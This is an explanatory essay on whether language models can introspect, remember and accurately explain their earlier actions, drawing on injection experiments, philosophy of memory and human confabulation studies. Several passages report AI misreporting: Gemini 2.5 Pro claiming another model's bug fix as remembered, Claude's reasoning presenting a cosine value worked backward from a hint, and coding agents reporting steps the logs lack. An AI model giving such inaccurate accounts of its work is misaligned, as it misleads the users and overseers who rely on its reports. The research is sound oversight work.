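*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, uses a task that a model can't solve with only a general sense that something is irregular. The prompt contains ten labeled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or inject nothing, and the model must answer with that token's label or "none". The text is the same in every version of a trial, and only the first token of the answer counts.

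The tests covered three models and used digits, letters and words as labels, in normal and shuffled order. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection, average (range) | Correct "none" without an injection, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
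| Gemma-3-12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

The averages include some poor results. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama usually reported a change that hadn't happened, correctly answering "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers chose the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

Two small groups of attention heads are largely responsible for the models' reports of an injected change. The first group, which the researchers call gate heads, is in the middle layers and affects whether the model reports a change at all. The second, one or two router heads in a later layer, helps select the position the model names. To test this division, the researchers combined the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another.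 The models named the position from the router heads' run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%.

The router heads paid more attention to the token after the altered one, but not to the altered token itself. They seem to rely on how the injection affected the processing of that next token.

This partly answers Singh and colleagues, because a model that detected only that something was wrong couldn't identify where. When the researchers put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting its vector, the models rarely picked out that position, so an out-of-place word doesn't have the same effect as an injection. Random vectors of the same size didn't have that effect either. But the models were never tested on whether they could distinguish an odd state caused by the text from one caused by an intervention, which Singh and colleagues found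 they couldn't do. The researchers also argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way, while Singh and colleagues require more than that.

The task doesn't address Lederman and Mahowald's objection, because the model reports only where the change was, not what it was. To explain a choice, an agent would need the content of its earlier state as well as the position.

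### Why a rebuilt cache would erase the evidence

All these experiments depend on a state that the text alone could not have produced, so their results are hard to apply to ordinary conversations.

If a server discarded the cache just before Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say "bread", then rebuilt it from the transcript, the new states would contain no trace of the injected concept. The model would presumably call the word an accident again. Rebuilding the cache would also erase the entries that Asvin G. and Lindsey moved from one prompt to another, and the injections in *Latent Introspection*. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, who ran that last study, write in an online summary that recomputing the cache makes no difference from the model's point of view. This is true of states that come from the text and the weights, but their injections would survive only if the server added the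 vector again.

In ordinary use, a model that consults its earlier states will usually give the same explanation it would give if it worked out its choice again. The experiments show that later answers can draw on earlier states, and that some models' answers do so when researchers make those states unusual. They can't show how often this happens when those states are ordinary and the transcript already suggests a good answer.

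The size of the effects doesn't provide an estimate either. An injected vector may be much stronger than a natural intention, or harder to use because it doesn't fit with anything around it. Training also makes a large difference. According to vgel and colleagues, Rivera and Africa trained a model to notice injections, and it detected 95.5% of concepts that weren't in its training and named 71.2% of them. This shows that the low rates in other models aren't a limit of the architecture.

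Researchers could interfere with the heads that read a model's earlier states while it explains its ordinary actions, and count how many of its explanations change. Comparing two natural states wouldn't help, because the same text gives the same states. The mechanistic study lists a step toward this experiment as future work, testing whether the gate heads contribute to reports that a model gives in its own words or without being asked.

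## Telling one's own earlier actions from someone else's

In Lindsey's forced-word test, the model had to judge whether it had meant to say a word that appeared in its own turn. People rarely face this question about their memories. Someone may doubt whether they locked the door, but if they clearly remember locking it, they don't wonder whether somebody else did.

### Remembering an action from the inside

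The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, compares two claims a speaker might make from memory, "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached" and "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The claim about John can be false even if the speaker remembers the scene perfectly, because the man who shouted may only have looked like John. The speaker can also misremember having shouted, but can't accurately remember shouting and be wrong only about who did it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification.

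Some memories of oneself lack this immunity. If a man says "I blushed" because he remembers seeing a blushing face in a mirror, the face may have been his twin's. The immunity applies only to actions that a person remembers "from the inside", as the one who acted.

Shoemaker traces the immunity to the requirement, which Martin and Deutscher also accept, that people can remember only events they were aware of at the time. He then imagines quasi-memory, a capacity without this requirement. Someone must have been aware of a quasi-remembered event when it happened, but not necessarily the person who now recalls it. *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006) explains that a person who quasi-remembers doing something can infer that somebody did it, but not that they did it themselves.

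In Shoemaker's first version, a quasi-memory only has to match someone's past experience. People could learn very little from such memories. Someone who quasi-remembered doing one thing and then another couldn't even be sure that the same person had done both. The second version also requires the experience to have caused the quasi-memory, in the same way that experiences cause ordinary memories.

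Salje (2024), in *Remember me?*, describes a case in which surgeons take the parts of Earl's brain that store his visit to the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona and graft them into Larry's. Larry has never been to Barcelona, but he wakes up with vivid impressions of sunlight coming through the windows and concludes that he was there. On Shoemaker's view, Larry has good evidence that somebody was there but is wrong about who it was.

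So people's immunity depends on how the world happens to work. In real life, the causal chain from an experience leads to only one person's memories. If people could split like amoebas, both halves would quasi-remember what the original person did, and neither could simply claim to be that person. Shoemaker also imagines blood transfusions that carry over a few of the donor's memories. In that case, people could still presume that an action they recalled from the inside was their own, but only because most of what they recalled came from their own past.

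### Evans's objection

The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that defining quasi-memory doesn't show that anyone could use it to learn about another person's past. In his view, memories always present the past as one's own. Larry therefore seems to remember being in the Sagrada Familia himself. Since he wasn't there, he has an illusion about his own past rather than knowledge of Earl's.

According to Morgan's *Memory without identity*, Coliva and several other philosophers take a middle position. They accept that Larry doesn't reason from the premise that he is the person his impressions come from. But they think his judgment still presupposes this, because he would have to give up the judgment if he found out about the surgery.

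Morgan defends Evans by arguing that this test proves too much. Suppose a woman judges that she is in pain, but she really has an itch caused by someone else's pain. If she found this out, she too would give up her judgment. Yet nobody concludes that people normally have to work out whose pain they are feeling. Morgan thinks Larry's case also fails to show that people have to work out whose past they remember.

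Salje agrees with Evans that the immunity survives, but thinks it has more than one explanation. "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought, and that could mean the person who is aware of it, the person whose brain produces it, or the person whose beliefs and experiences gave it its content. These are normally the same person, but in Larry's case they may not be, so it is unclear whom his "I" refers to.

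Others doubt that a memory could be transplanted intact from one person to another. Marya Schechtman argues that memories get some of their content from the rest of a person's psychology, so a transplant would lose some of that content. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that content depends instead on a person's relations to their physical and social surroundings.

### A turn with the wrong author

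Suppose a developer copies a shopping trip from one model's transcript into another model's conversation and labels the copied turns as the second model's own. When asked about the eggs, the second model says "I ordered four cartons". The number is correct, but the first model placed the order.

Evans's objection has little force here. The tool call and the store's confirmation are evidence that somebody placed the order, even if the turn is mislabeled. If the label turned out to be wrong, the model could change "I placed the order" to "somebody placed the order." It identified itself by a label, as the man in Shoemaker's example identified himself by a face in a mirror. If the developer had made up the whole trip, the model would also be wrong that anyone placed the order.

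In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on this label. They presented the same text as the model's own message, the user's message, or a system message, which normally contains a developer's instructions, and asked the model who had written it. The model hadn't necessarily written the text, so the experiment measured whether its answer followed the label, not whether it could identify the real author.

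Of 25 models with published weights, 13 represented text under their own label in a distinctive way, and 7 of these also said they had written it when asked. Qwen3.8-27B did so with a probability of 0.77 when the text was under its own label, and at most 0.07 when it was under another. None of the other 12 models claimed text in this way.

Li and colleagues then edited the representation in six models, changing eight directions in the activations at each layer. When they made the model's own message look like a user's, the model claimed the message as its own at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made models claim the user's messages, though in some models the effect was small. Throughout, the models correctly answered at least 93% of questions about a number in the message, so a model can report what a message contains and still be wrong about who wrote it.

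The edits also affected what models did. In one game, models were given a message whose writer claimed to have picked a secret number. A model that had written the message itself should wait for a guess, and otherwise it should make one. Editing the representation shifted which role the models took, even though nobody asked them who had written the message.

A model that consults a retained state could still make this mistake. Software can copy a KV cache, and a user can continue one conversation in several ways. Each copy would then have states from the same purchase. Researchers have also moved cache entries from one conversation to another. Branching, which Shoemaker had to imagine for people, is easy to produce in models, and the retained state may contain no sign that it has happened.

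### Who the earlier agent was

Even if nobody has tampered with the transcript, it may be unclear whether the model now answering is the agent that acted. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things a language model's "I" could refer to. One is the model in the abstract, meaning its architecture and weights. Another is the running process that produced the word, which may be serving many users at once. A third is the model together with the saved state of one conversation.

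In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists even though machines around the world run it.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a version of this view in which switching to a different model ends the virtual entity, even if the user sees one continuous conversation. It also describes views in which the candidate for a mind is a persona, a character that the model plays. A persona might exist only within one conversation or across many conversations with the same model. Either way, personas would have to be stable and distinct enough to tell apart.

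The table applies these views to five situations. "Yes" means that the agent that acted is the one now answering.

| | "I" is the weights | "I" is the running process | "I" is the conversation's virtual entity | "I" is the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks a follow-up question | Yes | Yes, until the process ends | Yes | Yes, if the persona hasn't changed |
| The service switches to a different model first | No | No | No, if a change of model ends the entity | No, if a persona belongs to one model |
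| The same model reads about the act in a new session | Yes | No | No | Yes, if a persona can span conversations |
| The user gives the model a new persona first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone has inserted another model's turn | No | No | No | No |

If the model did not perform the earlier act itself, it does not meet the requirement of past experience, so on a causal theory of memory it can at most quasi-remember the act. If it did perform the act, it may still lack a memory trace, as when it only reads about the act in a new session.

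Settling these cases by asking what the model remembers would be circular. *Identity-Less Personal Past* (Vanbeveren-Lee, 2025) explains that philosophers have raised this objection since the 18th century against John Locke, who is usually read as defining personal identity through memory. If people can remember only their own experiences, we have to know whose experience it was before we can call it a memory. Quasi-memory avoids the circle because investigators can establish the causal link first and then check whether it branched.

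Vanbeveren-Lee prefers Michaelian's 2024 theory, on which an agent could remember a purchase whether or not it was the buyer. But then remembering the purchase would be no evidence that the agent had made it.

A model's opinion about which deployments are itself doesn't settle the matter, because training can change that opinion. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to. Using the same description each time, they then told each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was the same self. The models said yes less than 1% of the time before this training, 70% after being taught that "I" meant their weights, 83% after being taught that it meant their preferences, and never after being taught that it meant one running process.

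### How often models notice inserted text

A model might also recognize its own writing without relying on the label. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites work by Panickssery, Ackerman and others showing that some models with assistant training can identify text they wrote even outside its original conversation, while base models can't. The paper reports that a sentence or two can be enough for this. It also tests which texts models would claim as their own when answering as various personas. It concludes that the model is recognizing the Assistant, the character that this training mainly shapes.

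Recognizing one's style is different from remembering what one wrote. A novelist may recognize a page as her own without remembering writing it, and a good imitation may fool her.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models notice text that someone else has inserted in their turns. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven phrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier content came from someone else.

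| What the researchers inserted | Share of insertions Opus 4.5 detected |
|---|---|
| The beginning of its reasoning | 34% |
| The first 25 words or so of its answer | 35% |
| A complete answer in an earlier turn | 9% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written in the conversation, but it detected only 9% of insertions when the inserted text was a complete earlier answer. Averaging its 100% accuracy on its own text with that 9% gives 54.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. This condition is the closest to asking an agent about something it did earlier. Several other models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost no insertions of any kind.

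With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Complete earlier answers remained harder, with even the better prompts raising its average accuracy only to about 70%. When the researchers asked only whether it had written every word of its previous turns, without mentioning tampering, it did worse than with the standard question.

The low rates need careful interpretation because Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself, in a separate request that asked it to argue for the other option. The researchers counted "not me" as correct because the text didn't come from the current conversation. But "me" is arguably the right answer if it refers to the model's weights.

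When Opus 4.5 rejected a view in an answer that someone had inserted under its name, it often still treated the answer as its own. In one case, the inserted answer stated a preference for an open-plan office over a private nook. Opus 4.5 chose the nook and explained that its first answer, which it had never given, had "leaned toward what sounds good socially".

### Cues that an outside reader could use

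The researchers also examined the reasoning in 2,322 cases where Opus 4.5 detected an insertion. When the inserted text was reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned odd structure, mainly a visible tag marking the start of the reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag when answering a casual question, but the researchers had no other way to insert reasoning in this model. The 95% detection rate may therefore be due more to this tag than to any knowledge of what the model had been thinking.

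For inserted openings, 77% of the explanations mentioned a voice unlike the model's own, and 57% mentioned content such as a claim to enjoy chewy candy. For complete earlier answers, half mentioned a contradiction between the two answers. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but another reader could use all of these cues by looking for contradictions or stray tags and comparing the style with samples of Opus 4.5's writing.

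When other models reworded the inserted text but kept its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, which confirmed that style matters. Gemini 3 Flash's odds didn't change. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions after seeing five of its own normal answers, so that they matched its usual style more closely, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. If it had been consulting a record of what it had generated, a better imitation shouldn't have made so much difference.

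In another test, the researchers replaced turns in conversations from public collections. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so they couldn't succeed by remembering them. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that were only asked to continue these conversations almost never mentioned the replacements.

Results on longer transcripts varied with the type of task. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 averaged 80% accuracy on transcripts of coding work but 52% on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the coding work and 74% on the chats.

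Some of this apparent ability came from a software quirk. The researchers' software added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed its attributions of the chats by 24 percentage points. The tags gave the model evidence that people reading the transcripts in the normal viewer couldn't see, but any other model given the same input would have had that evidence too.

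GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were also more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. This could be a reasonable guess that anyone who knew the models' success rates could make. Suppose one model succeeds on 70% of tasks and another on 50%, and each is equally likely to have done a given piece of work. The probability that the first model did it is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 58% if the work succeeded and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 38% if it failed.

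Models sometimes present a guess about who did the work as a memory. The researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked who had done it. Gemini claimed the fix as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." A user who relied on such answers to learn which model had made a change would tend to credit Gemini with other models' successes and miss some of its own failures.

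## Recalling a reason and constructing one

A person can remember an action without remembering the reason for it. A man may clearly recall taking a jar of honey from a shelf yesterday and have no idea why he wanted it. The agent that bought 72 eggs was in much the same position, because its transcript contained the order but no reason for it.

The question "why?" is also ambiguous. It can be about the consideration the man acted on, such as a low price, or about everything that influenced him, including the height of the shelf. He could remember acting on the price even if he never knew that the shelf mattered. Much of the disagreement about the human experiments comes from this ambiguity.

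### Causes that people don't mention

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually explain their behavior by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by consulting a memory of the mental process behind it. This judgment can feel like introspection. Their explanations are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passersby in a store which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. A survey of 378 people about four different nightgowns also found a preference for the one on the right.

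In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Studying the relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20% across eight such cues. The students remembered the pairs and their answers, but not the connection between them. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and instead said, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

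Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. One psychology professor said the solution had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Before giving the real hint, Maier showed some people a different one that he knew was useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

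People can also be wrong about their own earlier attitudes. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own views, which changed some students' opinions. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, those students reported their new opinions as their old ones. They seem to have inferred their earlier opinions from their current ones, much as a model might re-derive its reasons for an earlier action.

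If people explain themselves by judging what is plausible, an outsider should do equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee in her interview. The participants rated the applicant in four ways and estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who never read the application estimated how such facts would affect such ratings. The table gives the correlations.

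| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' estimates | Participants' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, and the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Comparing participants with observers is like giving another model the same transcript, except that the observers had less information. Equal accuracy alone wouldn't show that participants were guessing, but the two groups also made the same mistakes, which is hard to explain if participants were drawing on private knowledge of their reasons. The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because each one compares only five facts and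 uses group averages, which could hide individuals who knew what had swayed them.

### Objections to the stocking experiment

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would matter. Position may have been one of several causes, so shoppers could have been right that something else mattered more. Some may have denied position's influence to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also don't rule out that people could report such causes under other conditions, such as after training or when interrupted while choosing.

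The effect of position also varies. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* notes that later studies have found both a preference for items at the edges and an aversion to them.

*Stranger than Fiction* describes three imaginary shoppers who all say they chose the brightest stockings. Sylvia's pair looked brighter to her because of its position, so she is right about why she chose it, even though it wasn't actually brighter. Swati takes "why?" as a request to justify her choice, so she doesn't try to identify its causes. Only Roberto confabulates, because he says brightness caused his choice when other things did. The original experiment can't show how many shoppers were like each of them.

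*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the stockings for brightness, even if she doesn't know what made one pair seem brighter. This is a reasonable defense of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the stockings' position affected the choice. An agent could likewise report the consideration it acted on and still miss the influence of a reminder that the harness had inserted.

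### Defending a choice one didn't make

The detergent experiment can't show which individuals gave the wrong explanation. If 20 of 100 students say "Tide" after studying the word pair, about 10 of them would have said it anyway, and a student who credits his mother may be one of those 10. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can identify individual errors.

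Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterward that they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect. People noticed more often when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but the rate at the time of the switch was still no more than 27%.

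Three raters compared explanations given after a switch with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. One person who had chosen a blond woman said it was because of her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as a woman's smile when the picture in their hand showed a solemn woman. These participants seem to have remembered something of their real reason even though they didn't notice the switch.

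Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to say so. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss such changes when researchers take attention, engagement and social effects into account. The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than half of the switches, even for very different flavors such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

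A more serious limitation is that participants had convincing but false evidence of what they had chosen. People rarely have to allow for sleight of hand, so it was reasonable to trust the photograph. The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make, as Claude Opus 4.1 did when it gave a reason for a word that Lindsey had put in its answer. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent their explanations of real choices, because participants explained both kinds of choice so similarly. But the similarity shows only that a listener can't tell a remembered reason from an invented one by how confident or detailed it is.

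### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can partly trace how a model does a sum, though they can't trace how a shopper compared four pairs of stockings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that is now well out of date, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

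When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, it learned the two skills separately, and nothing in training required its explanations to match its method.

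The model may have taken the question as Swati did, as a request to show that 95 is correct. Carrying the 1 does show that, but it was a wrong account of what the model had just done, even though the answer was correct and the question came right after it.

Models other than Claude also add in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three of them represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add by manipulating those spirals. They didn't examine how the models explain their methods, but a model that adds this way and says it carries digits would be making the same mistake.

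### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

The model in the addition example explained itself after answering. Written reasoning comes before the answer, so it might be a more reliable guide to how the model reached it. To test this, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that someone else got a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, it was one of the causes, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

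Suppose adding a hint to 100 questions is followed by a changed answer on 60 of them, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those cases. In the other 40, the reasoning probably omits something that affected the answer. A few answers might have changed anyway because of sampling, so a careful experiment runs each question several times with the hint and several times without it.

Researchers were already reporting such omissions in 2023, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports them in newer models. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that such studies typically measure what models mention spontaneously, not what they could report if asked. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning might still identify it when asked. If it does mention the hint, it may have inferred the hint's influence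 from common sense, as any reader could.

In one example from Anthropic's study, Claude's reasoning was misleading as well as incomplete. Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the researchers found that it had worked backward from the hint by dividing 4 by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, they found an internal step corresponding to the square root of 64, and Claude's answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested.

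Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so it could have missed an attempt to calculate the cosine. The effect of changing the hint is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on seeing everything inside the model.

### Knowing one's own tendencies

A correct explanation that doesn't come from memory isn't necessarily a guess, because it can come from knowing something about how one chooses. A woman who has never viewed a particular apartment may already know that she cares more about quiet than about space, without recalling a choice or reading a record of one.

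Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can have this kind of knowledge. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. The options always differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. If $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is an option's value for it, converted to a common scale, the character prefers the option with the higher total:

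$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

For simplicity, suppose only two attributes matter, with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area. A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.7 for area gets 72 − 42 = 30. One that scores 0.4 and 0.1 gets 32 − 6 = 26, so Macbeth would choose the first condo. The models received 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

After training, the researchers estimated the weights each model actually used from thousands of new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those choices were made in different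 conversations.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights ($0.54^2 \approx 0.29$). This is impressive given that the models had never seen the weights, but it is too low to make a report about a single attribute trustworthy. When the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation researchers have found in people on a similar task is about 0.80.

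The extra training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is less informative about self-knowledge because a model that uses common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean can use the same common sense to guess the weights behind its choice.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have disposed it to describe that way of choosing, without introspection. Singh and colleagues call this stored self-knowledge, as opposed to real-time monitoring. Re-derivation is also possible. The prompt asked the model to consider a particular choice and report only the weights, so the model may have worked out the choice silently.

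An agent could use such knowledge to explain a purchase. If it knew that it generally prefers low unit prices, it might say that it ordered four cartons because they were cheaper per egg. It would take the number from the transcript and the reason from what it knows about itself. The explanation would be right if that preference led to the order, but wrong if the agent ordered four because it had misread the photo. Knowledge of one's tendencies is most useful for explaining typical actions, but people are more likely to ask about odd ones.

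### Testing whether a decision and a report share a mechanism

A model might report its weights accurately because the same internal representation produces both its choices and its reports, or because it has learned the two separately. Atkinson and colleagues proposed a way to tell these possibilities apart without reading the reports.

They first repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a model with 32 billion weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had never trained the model to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to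 report accurately.

Between the two stages, information about the preferences also moved five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use this information only if it appears early enough. In support of this, a model with 14 billion weights reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40.

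The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a single new character. Both adapters in a pair led to good choices, but only one led to accurate reports. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. This gives two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, which they compared using cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

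If two components contribute 3 and 1 to choosing, and 1 and 3 to reporting, the similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. The similarity would be 1 if they contributed in the same proportions to both. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. As a check, the researchers kept the components that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested how well those components worked on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

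The two groups overlap, so the test can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded in its decision process. Low similarity is weak evidence against a report, and Atkinson and colleagues note that a model could be a "correct confabulator", giving accurate reports through some unrelated process. They also tested only simple preferences and adapters, not fully trained models or ordinary explanations.

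Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show that a model was recalling its reasons. The models chose and reported in separate conversations, so no state from a particular choice was available when they reported. A model that re-derives its reasons should also score well, since it would use the same components to repeat the decision. The test can help separate a grounded report from a plausible story, but to show that a model remembers a particular decision, researchers would have to change its state during that decision, as the injection experiments do.

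### When written reasoning is evidence of the reason

Written reasoning is good evidence of why an agent acted when the action depended on it. Suppose an agent writes "this is a large household" before ordering four cartons. Researchers could rerun the agent from that point 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, and count how often it orders four. If it does so 90 times with the sentence, a drop to 10 without it would mean the sentence mattered, while a drop to 88 would mean it made little difference. The researchers would have to edit carefully, because models can react to text they wouldn't have written.

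The difficulty of the task also matters. Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so any steps it wrote for that sum might have had no effect on the answer. But if a model can multiply two eight-digit numbers only by writing out the steps, those steps are almost certainly part of how it gets the answer.

A sentence written before an action may not have affected it, as with the value Claude wrote down for the cosine before giving its final answer. A sentence that did affect the action may still be only part of the explanation. For example, something in the harness's instructions that the agent never mentioned might have led it to write about a large household.

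Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their reasoning, because this could teach them to be deceptive. If a developer rewarded reasoning for looking acceptable, the model might learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what it was actually doing.

Intermediate results can therefore be better evidence than stated motives. If Smith's agent had copied out his grocery list before shopping and the copy included eggs, that would be strong evidence that the agent had misread the list, even though the copy gives no reasons.

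## What a model's account is worth in holding someone accountable

When someone leaves an agent to do a task alone, they often read only its closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work such messages cover. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The software had logged the agents' 355,942 tool calls, so the researchers could compare each report with a record the agent hadn't written.

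On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers also had a language model list the kinds of action each report implied, such as reading, editing or running commands. These lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would match the log perfectly, so a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more when developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that leaves out a lot is only weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

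Many agents also stated a plan before they acted. The researchers turned the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ into sequences of action types, and found the longest series of actions, LCS, that any two of them share in the same order. They then calculated how far the work departed from the plan, and how much more closely the report resembled the plan than the log:

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

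Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one but doesn't run the tests, then reports that it read, edited and tested. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so the divergence is 1/3. The report contains all three steps of the plan but only two from the log, so the repair index is also 1/3.

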